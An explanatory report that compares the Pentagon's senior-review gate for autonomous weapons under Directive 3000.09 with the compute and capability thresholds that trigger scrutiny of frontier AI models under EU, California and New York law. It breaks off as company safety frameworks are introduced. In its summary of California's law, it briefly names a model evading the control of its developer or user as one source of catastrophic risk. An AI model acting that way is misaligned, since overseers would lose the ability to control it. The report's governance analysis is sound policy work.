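# Autonomous weapons review as a model for reviewing frontier AI

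## What is a review gate, and what can set one off?

A review gate is a point that a system may not pass until named people have examined and approved it. Governments require such gates for new medicines and aircraft. Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has also had one for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before it goes into use. The current rule is the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

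Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, face related scrutiny from both regulators and the companies that build them. A model usually gets this scrutiny because its developer used a great deal of computation to train it, or because it did well on a test of some dangerous skill. An autonomous weapon goes to senior officials because of what it does, and nobody has to show beforehand that it is especially likely to go wrong. Whether AI governance could borrow that approach depends on what each kind of rule catches and misses.

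### The parts of a gate

A town might require permission for any extension taller than four meters. The height limit is the *trigger*, the condition that decides whether a project must go through the review gate. The *stage* is the point at which the gate applies, in this case before the builders start to dig. A planning officer is the *reviewer*, and checks the plans against *acceptance criteria*, the stated evidence or performance that a project must show to pass, such as foundations of a certain depth. The officer can refuse permission. Someone else, perhaps the mayor after a bad storm, may be able to grant a *waiver*, an official decision to let a project go ahead without a review it would otherwise need.

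The Pentagon's gate for autonomous weapons has all of these parts, including a flow chart with a box marked "Do not develop or field the system" and a waiver that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant in cases of urgent military need.

A gate can be strong in one part and weak in another. If it has a wide trigger but no acceptance criteria, reviewers see everything and can approve anything. Strict criteria have little effect if almost nothing triggers a review, and a gate whose reviewers can't refuse is only a notification. Real rules sometimes combine approval for one office with notification for another. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a military test center, the Department of the Air Force (2026) requires the commander's approval for any hazard at the "High" risk level, while the safety offices further up the chain are notified within five working days after the commander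 has accepted the risk.

The trigger for a review and the criteria for passing it need not measure the same thing. Under the Department of Defense's directive, autonomy brings a weapon into review but does not settle the outcome. Only after this review begins do reviewers assess risk, verifying, among other things, that the design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes a similar separation for AI models. It proposes using the amount of training computation as a first filter for closer scrutiny, but never as the condition for going ahead, because computation is a poor guide to danger.

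### Four kinds of trigger

Suppose that the same town now has to decide which two-wheeled vehicles an inspector must examine before anyone rides them on the road.

An inspection rule could cover every vehicle with a motor. Having a motor is a *functional property*, meaning something a system is built to do or able to do, regardless of how likely or severe a failure would be. The rule would cover a slow electric moped but not a racing bicycle that reaches 70 km/h downhill. In the Pentagon's directive, the functional property is the ability to select and engage targets without an operator.

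Or the town could estimate, model by model, how often riders will crash and how serious their injuries will be, and inspect the models that come out above some limit. That is a trigger based on *assessed risk*. The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), which engineers know as MIL-STD-882E, defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with its probability. Severity runs from Catastrophic (such as a death or a loss of $10 million or more) down to Negligible (no lost work day and a loss under $100,000). Probability runs from Frequent through Probable, Occasional and Remote to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. An engineer looks up the pair in a table that gives a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. The risk of a catastrophic mishap is High if its probability is Occasional, meaning it is likely to happen sometime in the life of the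 item, Serious if Remote, and Medium if Improbable. An official with the right authority must accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it, and for High and Serious risks a representative of the users must also formally agree. The standard may not last in this form. DeLuca and Vega, two Pentagon engineering officials, reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that a working group had found 62 gaps in it and could recommend either revising it or canceling it in favor of an outside standard. The Air Force test center was still using the standard's risk table as a reference in May 2026.

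Engine size would be simpler, because the manufacturer knows the displacement of every engine and the town could inspect anything over 50 cubic centimeters. Bigger engines tend to go faster, so the town would be using an *input as a proxy* for what it worries about. A compute threshold does the same for AI. It triggers a review based on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Koessler and colleagues place compute two steps away from risk, since it stands in for what the model can do, which in turn stands in for the harm it might cause. They still favor it as an early filter because a developer can measure it easily and forecast it before training starts. But just as tuning can make an engine faster without making it bigger, better methods can make a model more capable without more compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold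 Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data, optimization and model designs can have this effect, and that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. A fixed threshold therefore lets more capable models through as methods improve. One remedy is to use "effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for such gains. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats it, along with risk estimates and capability tests, as another way to tell riskier models from safer ones.

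Finally, the town could use a *measured capability*, testing each vehicle on a track and inspecting any that exceeds 45 km/h. For AI models the equivalent is a capability threshold, such as a finding that a model can give serious help with a biological weapon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the developers whose safety frameworks use such thresholds to trigger stronger controls. A capability is more closely tied to harm than engine size is, and Koessler and colleagues judge it easier to evaluate than risk itself. Capability still leaves out factors such as how many people would want to misuse the system, how competent they are, and how well prepared everyone else is.

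Functional properties and measured capabilities both concern what a system can do, and the border between them is not sharp. In practice, they differ in how people identify them. An engineer can tell from the drawings that a vehicle has a motor, but finding its top speed requires a good test of the finished vehicle. Autonomy can be either. In the Pentagon's rule it is a feature of the design, whereas companies that include it in their AI frameworks treat it as a capability and look for it with model evaluations.

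### The case for a functional property

Assessed risk seems the obvious trigger for a review meant to prevent harm, because it is the only one of the four that directly concerns harm. Koessler and colleagues agree that it is ideal in theory, but it is difficult to estimate.

Some industries can put a number on acceptable risk. The US aviation regulator's figure for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing safely and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. Maritime regulators took their benchmark for weighing risk against benefit from aviation, in part because aviation has good statistical data. A new technology has no such data.

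The Pentagon's safety engineers ran into this problem with software. Hardware parts wear out at rates that engineers can study, but most software serves one application, and the same methods don't suit its reliability. According to the Department of Defense's safety standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". For software, the standard therefore keeps severity but replaces probability with the software's degree of control over the hardware. In the top category, Autonomous, the software controls potentially dangerous equipment and no person or safety device has a chance to detect a problem and step in. In the next, Semi-Autonomous, an independent safeguard has time to act. In the lower categories, the software issues commands that someone else must complete, only supplies information, or has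 no bearing on safety.

An engineer combines the category with the severity to get a number from 1 to 5, which determines how much checking the software needs. At 1, the program must analyze requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing. At 4, safety testing is enough. The standard states that this table is not an assessment of risk, although it resembles the risk table. The table is at least partly a functional trigger, and the military's main method for assessing risk includes it because the probability needed to assess risk was missing.

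Frontier AI has the same gap and some others. Koessler and colleagues point out that few past incidents exist to learn from, so risk estimates rest on modeling and expert judgment. They add that such estimates are unreliable for the worst outcomes, which are rare and large, and that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence on would-be attackers. They conclude that, for now, risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them.

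The second reason is timing. A crash record is available only after people have been riding for years, and a track test needs at least a prototype. A functional property appears in the specification, so a reviewer can act on it while it is still easy to change course. The Pentagon gives the first of its two approvals before formal development, when there may be no finished weapon to test.

If crossing a risk limit brings delay, whoever estimates the risk has a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want with "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest checks by regulators, the use of outside assessors, or breaking a risk into steps and giving each step to a different assessor. A rule that depends on whether an operator picks the target leaves less room for manipulation, though people can still argue about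 what counts as picking.

All of these reasons treat the functional property as a proxy for risk, which is hard to measure. For some people, though, autonomy itself is what needs review. They think a person should decide when to use force, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes, so even a perfectly safe autonomous weapon should be reviewed. The first policy in the Department of Defense's directive partly reflects this view, since it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the directive exempts autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, which is hard to explain unless the degree of harm also matters.

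### What a functional trigger gets wrong

Two invented devices show the drawback. The first is a net launcher that guards a fenced, unoccupied storage yard. Once someone switches it on, it picks out small drones and fires nets at them with no operator watching. The worst likely outcome is that it brings down a friendly survey drone worth $5,000 at some point in its life. The second is a homing missile that flies only at the target its operator has chosen. At some point in the launcher's life, a flaw in the fuze is likely to make a missile explode as it leaves the tube and kill the crew.

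A trigger based on autonomy requires review of the net launcher but not the missile. Under the Pentagon's directive, three of the department's most senior officials would review the launcher, because a net is kinetic force and no operator supervises the launcher. A radio jammer, which does about the same damage to the same drones, would have been exempt as non-kinetic force. A trigger set at the High level of the military risk table requires review of the missile but not the launcher. The launcher's mishap is Occasional and its $5,000 loss is Negligible, so its risk is Low. The missile's mishap is also Occasional, but its severity is Catastrophic, so its risk is High.

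The example is designed to make the functional trigger look foolish, and it assumes that somebody knows about the fuze and how often it fails. With a new missile, "Occasional" would be a judgment. If the manufacturer's engineers argued it down to "Remote", the level would fall to Serious, and the missile would no longer meet the trigger. The functional trigger can't be avoided this way, because changing one word in an assessment wouldn't turn the net launcher into a weapon with an operator.

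In practice, the missile would still get some scrutiny. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, a Pentagon news report (Garamone, 2023), describes the senior review as "something more" on top of the testing, reviews and management oversight that every weapon gets. A weapon that the functional trigger misses therefore loses one layer of scrutiny, a much smaller loss than in a field where the gate is the only layer. A false alarm takes up the time of very senior people and delays a harmless product. Exemptions can reduce these burdens, but each one moves the rule back toward a judgment about harm and gives designers another way to build a product that avoids review.

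Koessler and colleagues raise a further objection. They direct it at capability thresholds, but it also applies to functional properties. A risk limit can use one unit, such as expected deaths, for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. If rule-makers instead write a separate trigger for each feature, the triggers may be set at quite different levels of danger, and reviewers may then spend their effort in the wrong places without anyone noticing.

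The software method in the military standard handles the two devices better than either trigger alone. The net launcher's software is Autonomous, but its worst mishap is Negligible, so it gets a 4 and needs only safety testing. The missile's firing software falls in the third of the five control categories, two below Autonomous, if the operator must complete each command and the software has redundant safeguards. But its worst mishap is Catastrophic, so it still gets a 2 and needs a full analysis of requirements, architecture and design. The method works because a designer can usually say how bad a weapon's worst accident would be without knowing how often to expect it, since a warhead, for example, has a known size. For a general-purpose AI model, whose uses nobody can list in advance, the severity is uncertain too.

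## How does the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons work?

Directive 3000.09 is an internal order of the US Department of Defense, which can rewrite it without Congress. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, approved the current text, which took effect on January 25, 2023 and binds the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a rewrite, due in early September. As of early December, the 2023 text still seemed to be the latest public version.

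The directive allows the military to build weapons that choose their own targets, but some of them need senior approval first. Some people mistake it for a ban on weapons that fire without a person's approval. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that policy required a human somewhere in the decision cycle to authorize each engagement. The Washington think tank CSIS said he was simply wrong in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

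### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. Selecting means identifying a single target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The definition does not depend on whether the weapon uses artificial intelligence. A gun that follows a simple radar rule is autonomous if it picks out aircraft and fires on them by itself, while a missile with an advanced neural network is not autonomous if a person chooses every target.

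Some autonomous weapons are *operator-supervised*, meaning they are designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon fails. These weapons are still autonomous because they fire unless the operator stops them.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Only that selection must be left to the operator. The weapon can find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to the target in its final approach.

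A specific target group has to be a discrete set of things, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. If an officer marks four tanks on a screen and fires a weapon at them, the officer has selected the targets and the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the officer instead tells the weapon to attack any tank of a given model in the valley, the weapon selects the targets and is autonomous.

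Homing missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify. Such a missile flies toward an area, switches on its seeker and homes in on what the seeker finds, perhaps when the crew can no longer redirect it. Although its capabilities alone make it look autonomous, the Department of Defense counts it as semi-autonomous if the crew relies on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the targets an operator chose.

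A weapon is therefore classed as autonomous because of what it can do, but as semi-autonomous because of what people intend it to do. For a lock-on-after-launch missile, the category depends on the crew's procedures as well as the hardware, so an engineer couldn't always determine it from the drawings alone. This leaves some room for argument about whether borderline designs need review.

### Exclusions and exemptions

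A system can avoid senior review through an exclusion or an exemption. An *exclusion* frees it from the whole directive, including the rules on design and testing, while an *exemption* removes only the need for senior review.

The Department of Defense excludes the following:

- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as a reconnaissance drone that flies itself
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
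- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- systems that are not weapon systems

Some of the systems the department excluded from the directive would otherwise arguably count as autonomous weapons. No operator chooses who sets off a mine, for example. The directive also would not cover software that broke into enemy networks and decided by itself which machines to disable, however much damage it did.

The review excludes systems that aren't weapons, but it is unclear whether that exclusion should cover targeting software, which may greatly influence who gets attacked without firing anything itself. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the department treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under that definition, a drone might be only one component of the system officials have to review.

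The four exemptions are in paragraph 1.2.d of the directive:

- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which people intend them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are exempt if they attack materiel in local defense of crewed platforms or installations with personnel, and do so to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks (attacks that leave little time to respond or are meant to overwhelm the defense by their numbers).
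- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they attack materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operational deployment.
- Autonomous weapons are exempt if they apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, as some jammers do.

All the exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only materiel (equipment) targets. An autonomous weapon intended to select people as targets therefore always needs senior review, even if an operator supervises it and it is defending a base.

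The directive contains no explanation of the exemptions, but the one for crewed ships and bases has a plausible rationale. If twenty missiles arrive within a minute, a person can't select them as targets one at a time, and everyone aboard could die if the ship holds fire. That argument is weaker for uncrewed vehicles, yet the exemption for defending them is wider in one respect, because it applies even when the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack.

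Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and reviews, including a legal review. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, whose office oversees the buying and upkeep of weapons, must make sure that acquisition guidance requires a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt. Programs should make this record before formal development and again before fielding. The sponsoring service initially judges whether its own weapon needs review, although it can ask for advice.

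### The two approvals

Before a weapon subject to review enters formal development, the Department of Defense requires approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. All three officials must approve each time, so any one of them can block the weapon. The directive sets no deadline for their decision and has no procedure for appealing a refusal.

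For a major acquisition program, *formal development* begins at Milestone B, the decision that moves a program from maturing its technology to full engineering work. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology phase. Research, concept studies and early prototypes therefore come before senior officials review the weapon. By then, engineers may have spent years on it, though the largest spending usually comes later.

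*Fielding* means making a weapon available for operational use or putting it into such use. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count, so a service can fire an autonomous weapon on a range and take it on maneuvers before it has approval to field it. Sending a prototype into operations does count, whatever acquisition route produced it, and the definition specifically includes prototypes from technology demonstrations. Without that wording, a service could use an experimental weapon in combat for years without approval by calling it a prototype.

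A weapon that the department develops and fields needs both approvals. The wording suggests that a weapon bought ready-made would need only the approval before fielding, because it never went through formal development in the department.

The head of the military department or agency that sponsors a weapon must submit it for review. The request goes to the Under Secretary for Policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. At each stage the three officials verify seven points, including the role of human judgment and the completion of a legal review. Before development they look mainly at the design and test plans, and before fielding they look at the test results.

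Because such senior officials can't study every weapon in detail, the directive gives them an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. Its members represent the under secretaries involved, the department's top lawyer, its chief AI officer, its head of operational testing and four parts of the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or active-duty service members, so contractors can't be members. The group supports the officials during a review and, if a military service asks, advises on whether a weapon needs review and on problems that a review might raise. It can't approve or refuse a weapon.

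### Modified weapons and waivers

The Department of Defense requires an approved weapon to go back through both stages if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved. Smaller changes stay under the existing approval. The directive has no numerical test for a "substantial" difference, so a software update that improves target recognition might or might not require a new review.

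The expected-countermeasures criterion is unusual because a weapon could need a new review without any change to its design. For example, officials might approve a drone on the assumption that the enemy has no decoys. If the service then adapts the drone for an enemy that uses thousands of decoys, the evidence behind the original approval may no longer apply.

Adding autonomy to an existing weapon also triggers senior review unless an exemption applies. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. An exemption therefore depends on how the military uses the weapon after delivery as well as on the sponsor's original paperwork.

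Any of the three under secretaries involved in the reviews, or the Vice Chairman, can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review and its requirements in cases of urgent need. The clause does not define "urgent", set an expiration date for waivers, or require that they be published or reported to Congress. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants tighter rules on such weapons, considers the waiver one of the directive's significant loopholes. The concern that even a few weeks' delay in a war may lead to deaths is a better argument for a temporary waiver than for an open-ended one.

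### Two weapons in the flow chart

The logic of the directive's flow chart comes down to four questions, and a yes to any of them takes the weapon out of senior review:

1. Is the weapon covered by a previous senior approval, or intended only for semi-autonomous use?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel to defend crewed platforms or installations against time-critical or saturation attacks?
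3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel?

Suppose a destroyer has a new gun. Once a sailor turns it on, its radar picks out incoming missiles, and the gun fires at them without waiting for a command. The sailor watches a screen and can stop it at any time.

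The answer to the first question is no, because the gun is new and chooses its own targets. The answer to the second is yes, because an operator supervises the gun and it targets missiles to protect a crewed ship from a time-critical attack. The navy can go ahead under its normal acquisition rules and should record why it considers the gun exempt.

Small changes could alter this result. If the sailor had no way to stop the gun, it would not be operator-supervised and would need senior review. If the navy put it on an uncrewed ship, with a supervisor ashore, the answer to the second question would be no but the answer to the third would be yes. If the destroyer used the gun to hunt for missile launchers along an enemy coast, that use would not count as defense under the exemptions, so the commander would need specific approval even though the hardware hadn't changed.

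A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area before diving onto a target. Such a drone could have two modes. In operator mode, a soldier marks a vehicle on the video feed and the drone attacks that vehicle. In search mode, the soldier draws a box on a map, and the drone attacks anything inside the box that its software recognizes as a certain model of tank.

If operator mode were the only mode, the drone would be semi-autonomous and exempt. Search mode makes it autonomous, because a model of tank is a type of target and the soldier hasn't selected any particular tank. The department requires senior approval for weapons with both kinds of mode, unless another exemption applies. None does, because the drone hunts tanks rather than defending a platform or installation, and it kills with explosives. Giving the soldier an abort button would make search mode operator-supervised,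 but the drone would still need review.

The army would therefore submit the drone for review before formal development. It could develop the drone only if all three officials approved. Engineers could then build it, test search mode with live warheads and take it on exercises. The army would need the second set of approvals before giving the drone to a unit for operations. If engineers later trained the software to recognize missile boats, the army would probably need both sets of approvals again, because the targets would be new and the drone would be moving from land to sea.

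The army could avoid senior review by removing search mode. If it left search mode in the software but told soldiers never to use it, it would be less clear whether the weapon needed review, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether people intend them to have an autonomous mode.

### From the 2012 directive to the 2023 version

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the original directive on November 21, 2012. It was the first US policy on autonomy in weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The department updated job titles and references in 2017 but made no major policy change until 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, published an annotated edition of the revised version for the think tank CNAS.

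The Department of Defense rewrote its autonomous weapons directive in 2023 partly for administrative reasons. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as first published, required the department to reissue the directive, cancel it or certify it as current. When the department announced the new version, it cited its rules on reissuing directives, along with changes in the department and in the world. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023), Michael Horowitz, who directed the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, said the department also wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to have a common understanding of what the directive meant.

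Much of the 2023 text clarifies the 2012 version. The Department of Defense added definitions of "formal development", "fielding" and "specific target group", a flow chart, and an explicit rule for sending modified weapons back through senior review. The 2012 version already required new testing after changes. The department also added the working group and requirements for weapons that use AI, which the 2012 version did not address. One interviewee told Breaking Defense that the older version was more ambiguous, and that the new one let project managers proceed with a clear idea of the requirements they would have to meet.

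Two other changes exempted more weapons from senior review. The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons used for fixed defense of crewed installations or onboard defense of crewed platforms. The 2023 version extended this exemption to networked defense, so a launcher on one ship can now protect another ship without senior review. It also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

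The 2012 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covered those on uncrewed platforms only if they were designed not to start choosing new targets when they lost communications. The 2023 revision dropped this condition. The change may matter little in practice, because a weapon intended to choose targets after losing contact would be autonomous under the current definition anyway. But the old condition required engineers to plan for this particular failure, and they now have to infer that requirement from more general rules.

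The approving officials also changed. In 2012, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics approved weapons both before development and before fielding. The department later split the last job in two, so the research chief now takes part before development and the acquisition chief before fielding. The Vice Chairman has replaced the Chairman.

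In 2012 the Deputy Secretary could waive the review requirements except for the legal review, but the 2023 waiver clause drops that exception. A separate paragraph, which the waiver clause does not cover, still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews. A waiver would therefore not remove the duty to check that a weapon is lawful, but the three senior officials might never confirm that the check took place.

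Garamone reported at the time that the core of the directive was unchanged. Human Rights Watch agreed that the new version did not radically change the old policy, but saw this as a failing because many of the earlier weaknesses remained.

### The order to rewrite it in 2026

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on AI in national security. It gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defense secretary, 90 days to issue an updated directive. The department must then review the directive every year to keep up with advances in AI. The 2012 version had stayed in force for more than ten years.

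The memorandum contains no instructions about the senior review, the exemptions or the waiver. The update must fit the administration's wider policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The policy also requires rigorous testing, systems that people can monitor and correct, and commanders who remain accountable. An official could cite the first aim to argue for removing one of the two approvals, or the other aims to argue for keeping both. The memorandum creates no legally enforceable rights, so outsiders can't sue if the department misses the deadline.

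A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. Gallego (2026) was concerned that a revision might speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop reported that he warned of friendly fire and civilian harm. He said an adversary might trigger such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, and the host country might then restrict American access to its bases or airspace. He asked Hegseth to reply by June 26.

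Others focused on the definitions. In late July, while the update was still pending, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for revising the existing definitions rather than starting again. CSIS's proposal to count targeting software as a weapon would be a larger change, since it would extend the review requirement to systems that never carry a warhead.

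The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. The department normally posts new directives on its *DoW Issuances* page, but there seem to have been no news reports of a replacement by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or finished a new version without announcing it. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision of a related document, its targeting doctrine, without public disclosure, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. The new doctrine allows for the possibility that future warfare will require "completely autonomous systems".

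Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been reorganizing the people who buy and use these weapons. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners want it to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027, and that they intend to consult Congress by the end of 2026 about giving it acquisition powers like those of a military service. None of the milestones she lists concerns Directive 3000.09.

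The new Autonomous Warfare Command could reveal a gap in the 2023 directive. The duty to submit weapons for senior review falls on the heads of the military departments, the directors of defense agencies and field activities, and only one combatant commander, the head of Special Operations Command. If Autonomous Warfare Command begins developing its own weapons, they would still need senior approval, but the directive would not specify who had to request it unless the department added the command's head to the list.

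## What sets off review of frontier AI models?

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the Pentagon's single flow chart. The European Union, California and New York decide which models get scrutiny mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, while the leading developers test their models for dangerous skills. A developer covered by these laws may have to test a model or tell the authorities about it, but none of the laws requires official approval before release. The companies' own leaders decide whether a model that has reached a certain level of dangerous skill can go ahead.

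### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because showing this for every new model would take a lot of testing, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as amended up to July 27, 2026, still gives that figure.

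The EU, then, uses compute in place of a measured capability. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent, so a small model that turned out to be dangerous could still come under the Act. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of compute.

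A model also has to count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two indicative criteria for this, a lower compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both, but the rules don't cover it if it can do nothing else competently. In exceptional cases, they do cover a model below 10^23 FLOP if it is good at a wide range of tasks. The deciding factor is generality, a functional property, and compute is a quick way of guessing whether a model has it.

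The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Since companies reserve computing resources well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the company calculated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep counting the compute used in training and later changes to the model. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before anyone can test it.

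The company must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Risk assessment continues throughout the model's life, which the Commission considers to begin with the main training run, and should be more thorough before key decisions. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases publicly. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

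A company can contest the presumption in its notice, but it bears the burden of proving that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It can use benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The European Commission strongly advises adding anything else that bears on the model's abilities, such as its architecture and training techniques. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so the presumption should be easier to rebut for a model at 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP than for one at 9 x 10^25.

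If a company says that its model is harmless because filters block dangerous requests, the Commission answers that the model still poses systemic risks and that the filters count toward the duty to reduce them. The Pentagon is more lenient on this point, since an operator's power to stop a defensive weapon is part of what exempts the weapon from senior review.

The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

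The Commission's standard for "the most advanced models" rises with each new leading model, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it. As the gap between them grows, more models exceed the threshold without being near the frontier, and more companies have a reason to contest the presumption.

### California and New York

California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes by the developer. Someone who intends to use that much compute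 counts as a "frontier developer" as soon as training starts.

The California law has no rebuttable presumption and gives no one the power to designate models. Whether it covers a foundation model depends only on whether the model is above the threshold, not on how well it performs or how dangerous it is. Lawmakers seem to have known this, because they wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

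The law has a second test for the heavier duties, which apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. This "large frontier developer" test picks out companies that can afford the work. Because it is based on the company and not the system, it is not one of the four kinds of trigger.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report by the time it releases a new frontier model, covering such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

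Large developers must do more:

- publish a safety framework, which includes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- describe in the framework how they review those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- summarize the results of their risk assessments when they release a model
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months

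California's compute trigger therefore leads to a capability trigger that each company writes for itself. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the law as a first step, in which the state requires structured transparency and gathers evidence for later regulation.

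The law specifies the kind of harm companies should look for. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". Autonomy is therefore part of the definition of harm, but it does not affect which models the law covers.

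New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's 10^26 figure, its way of counting and its $500 million revenue test. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the earlier version defined large developers by compute. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

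New York allows only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Its law also comes closest of the three to requiring approval in advance, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, plus any other information the responsible office requires. The office does not have to find the model safe before the company can go ahead.

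### What the companies look for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and describes what the company will do when a model has them. All three have rewritten their policies at least once, so any definition cited from them needs a date.

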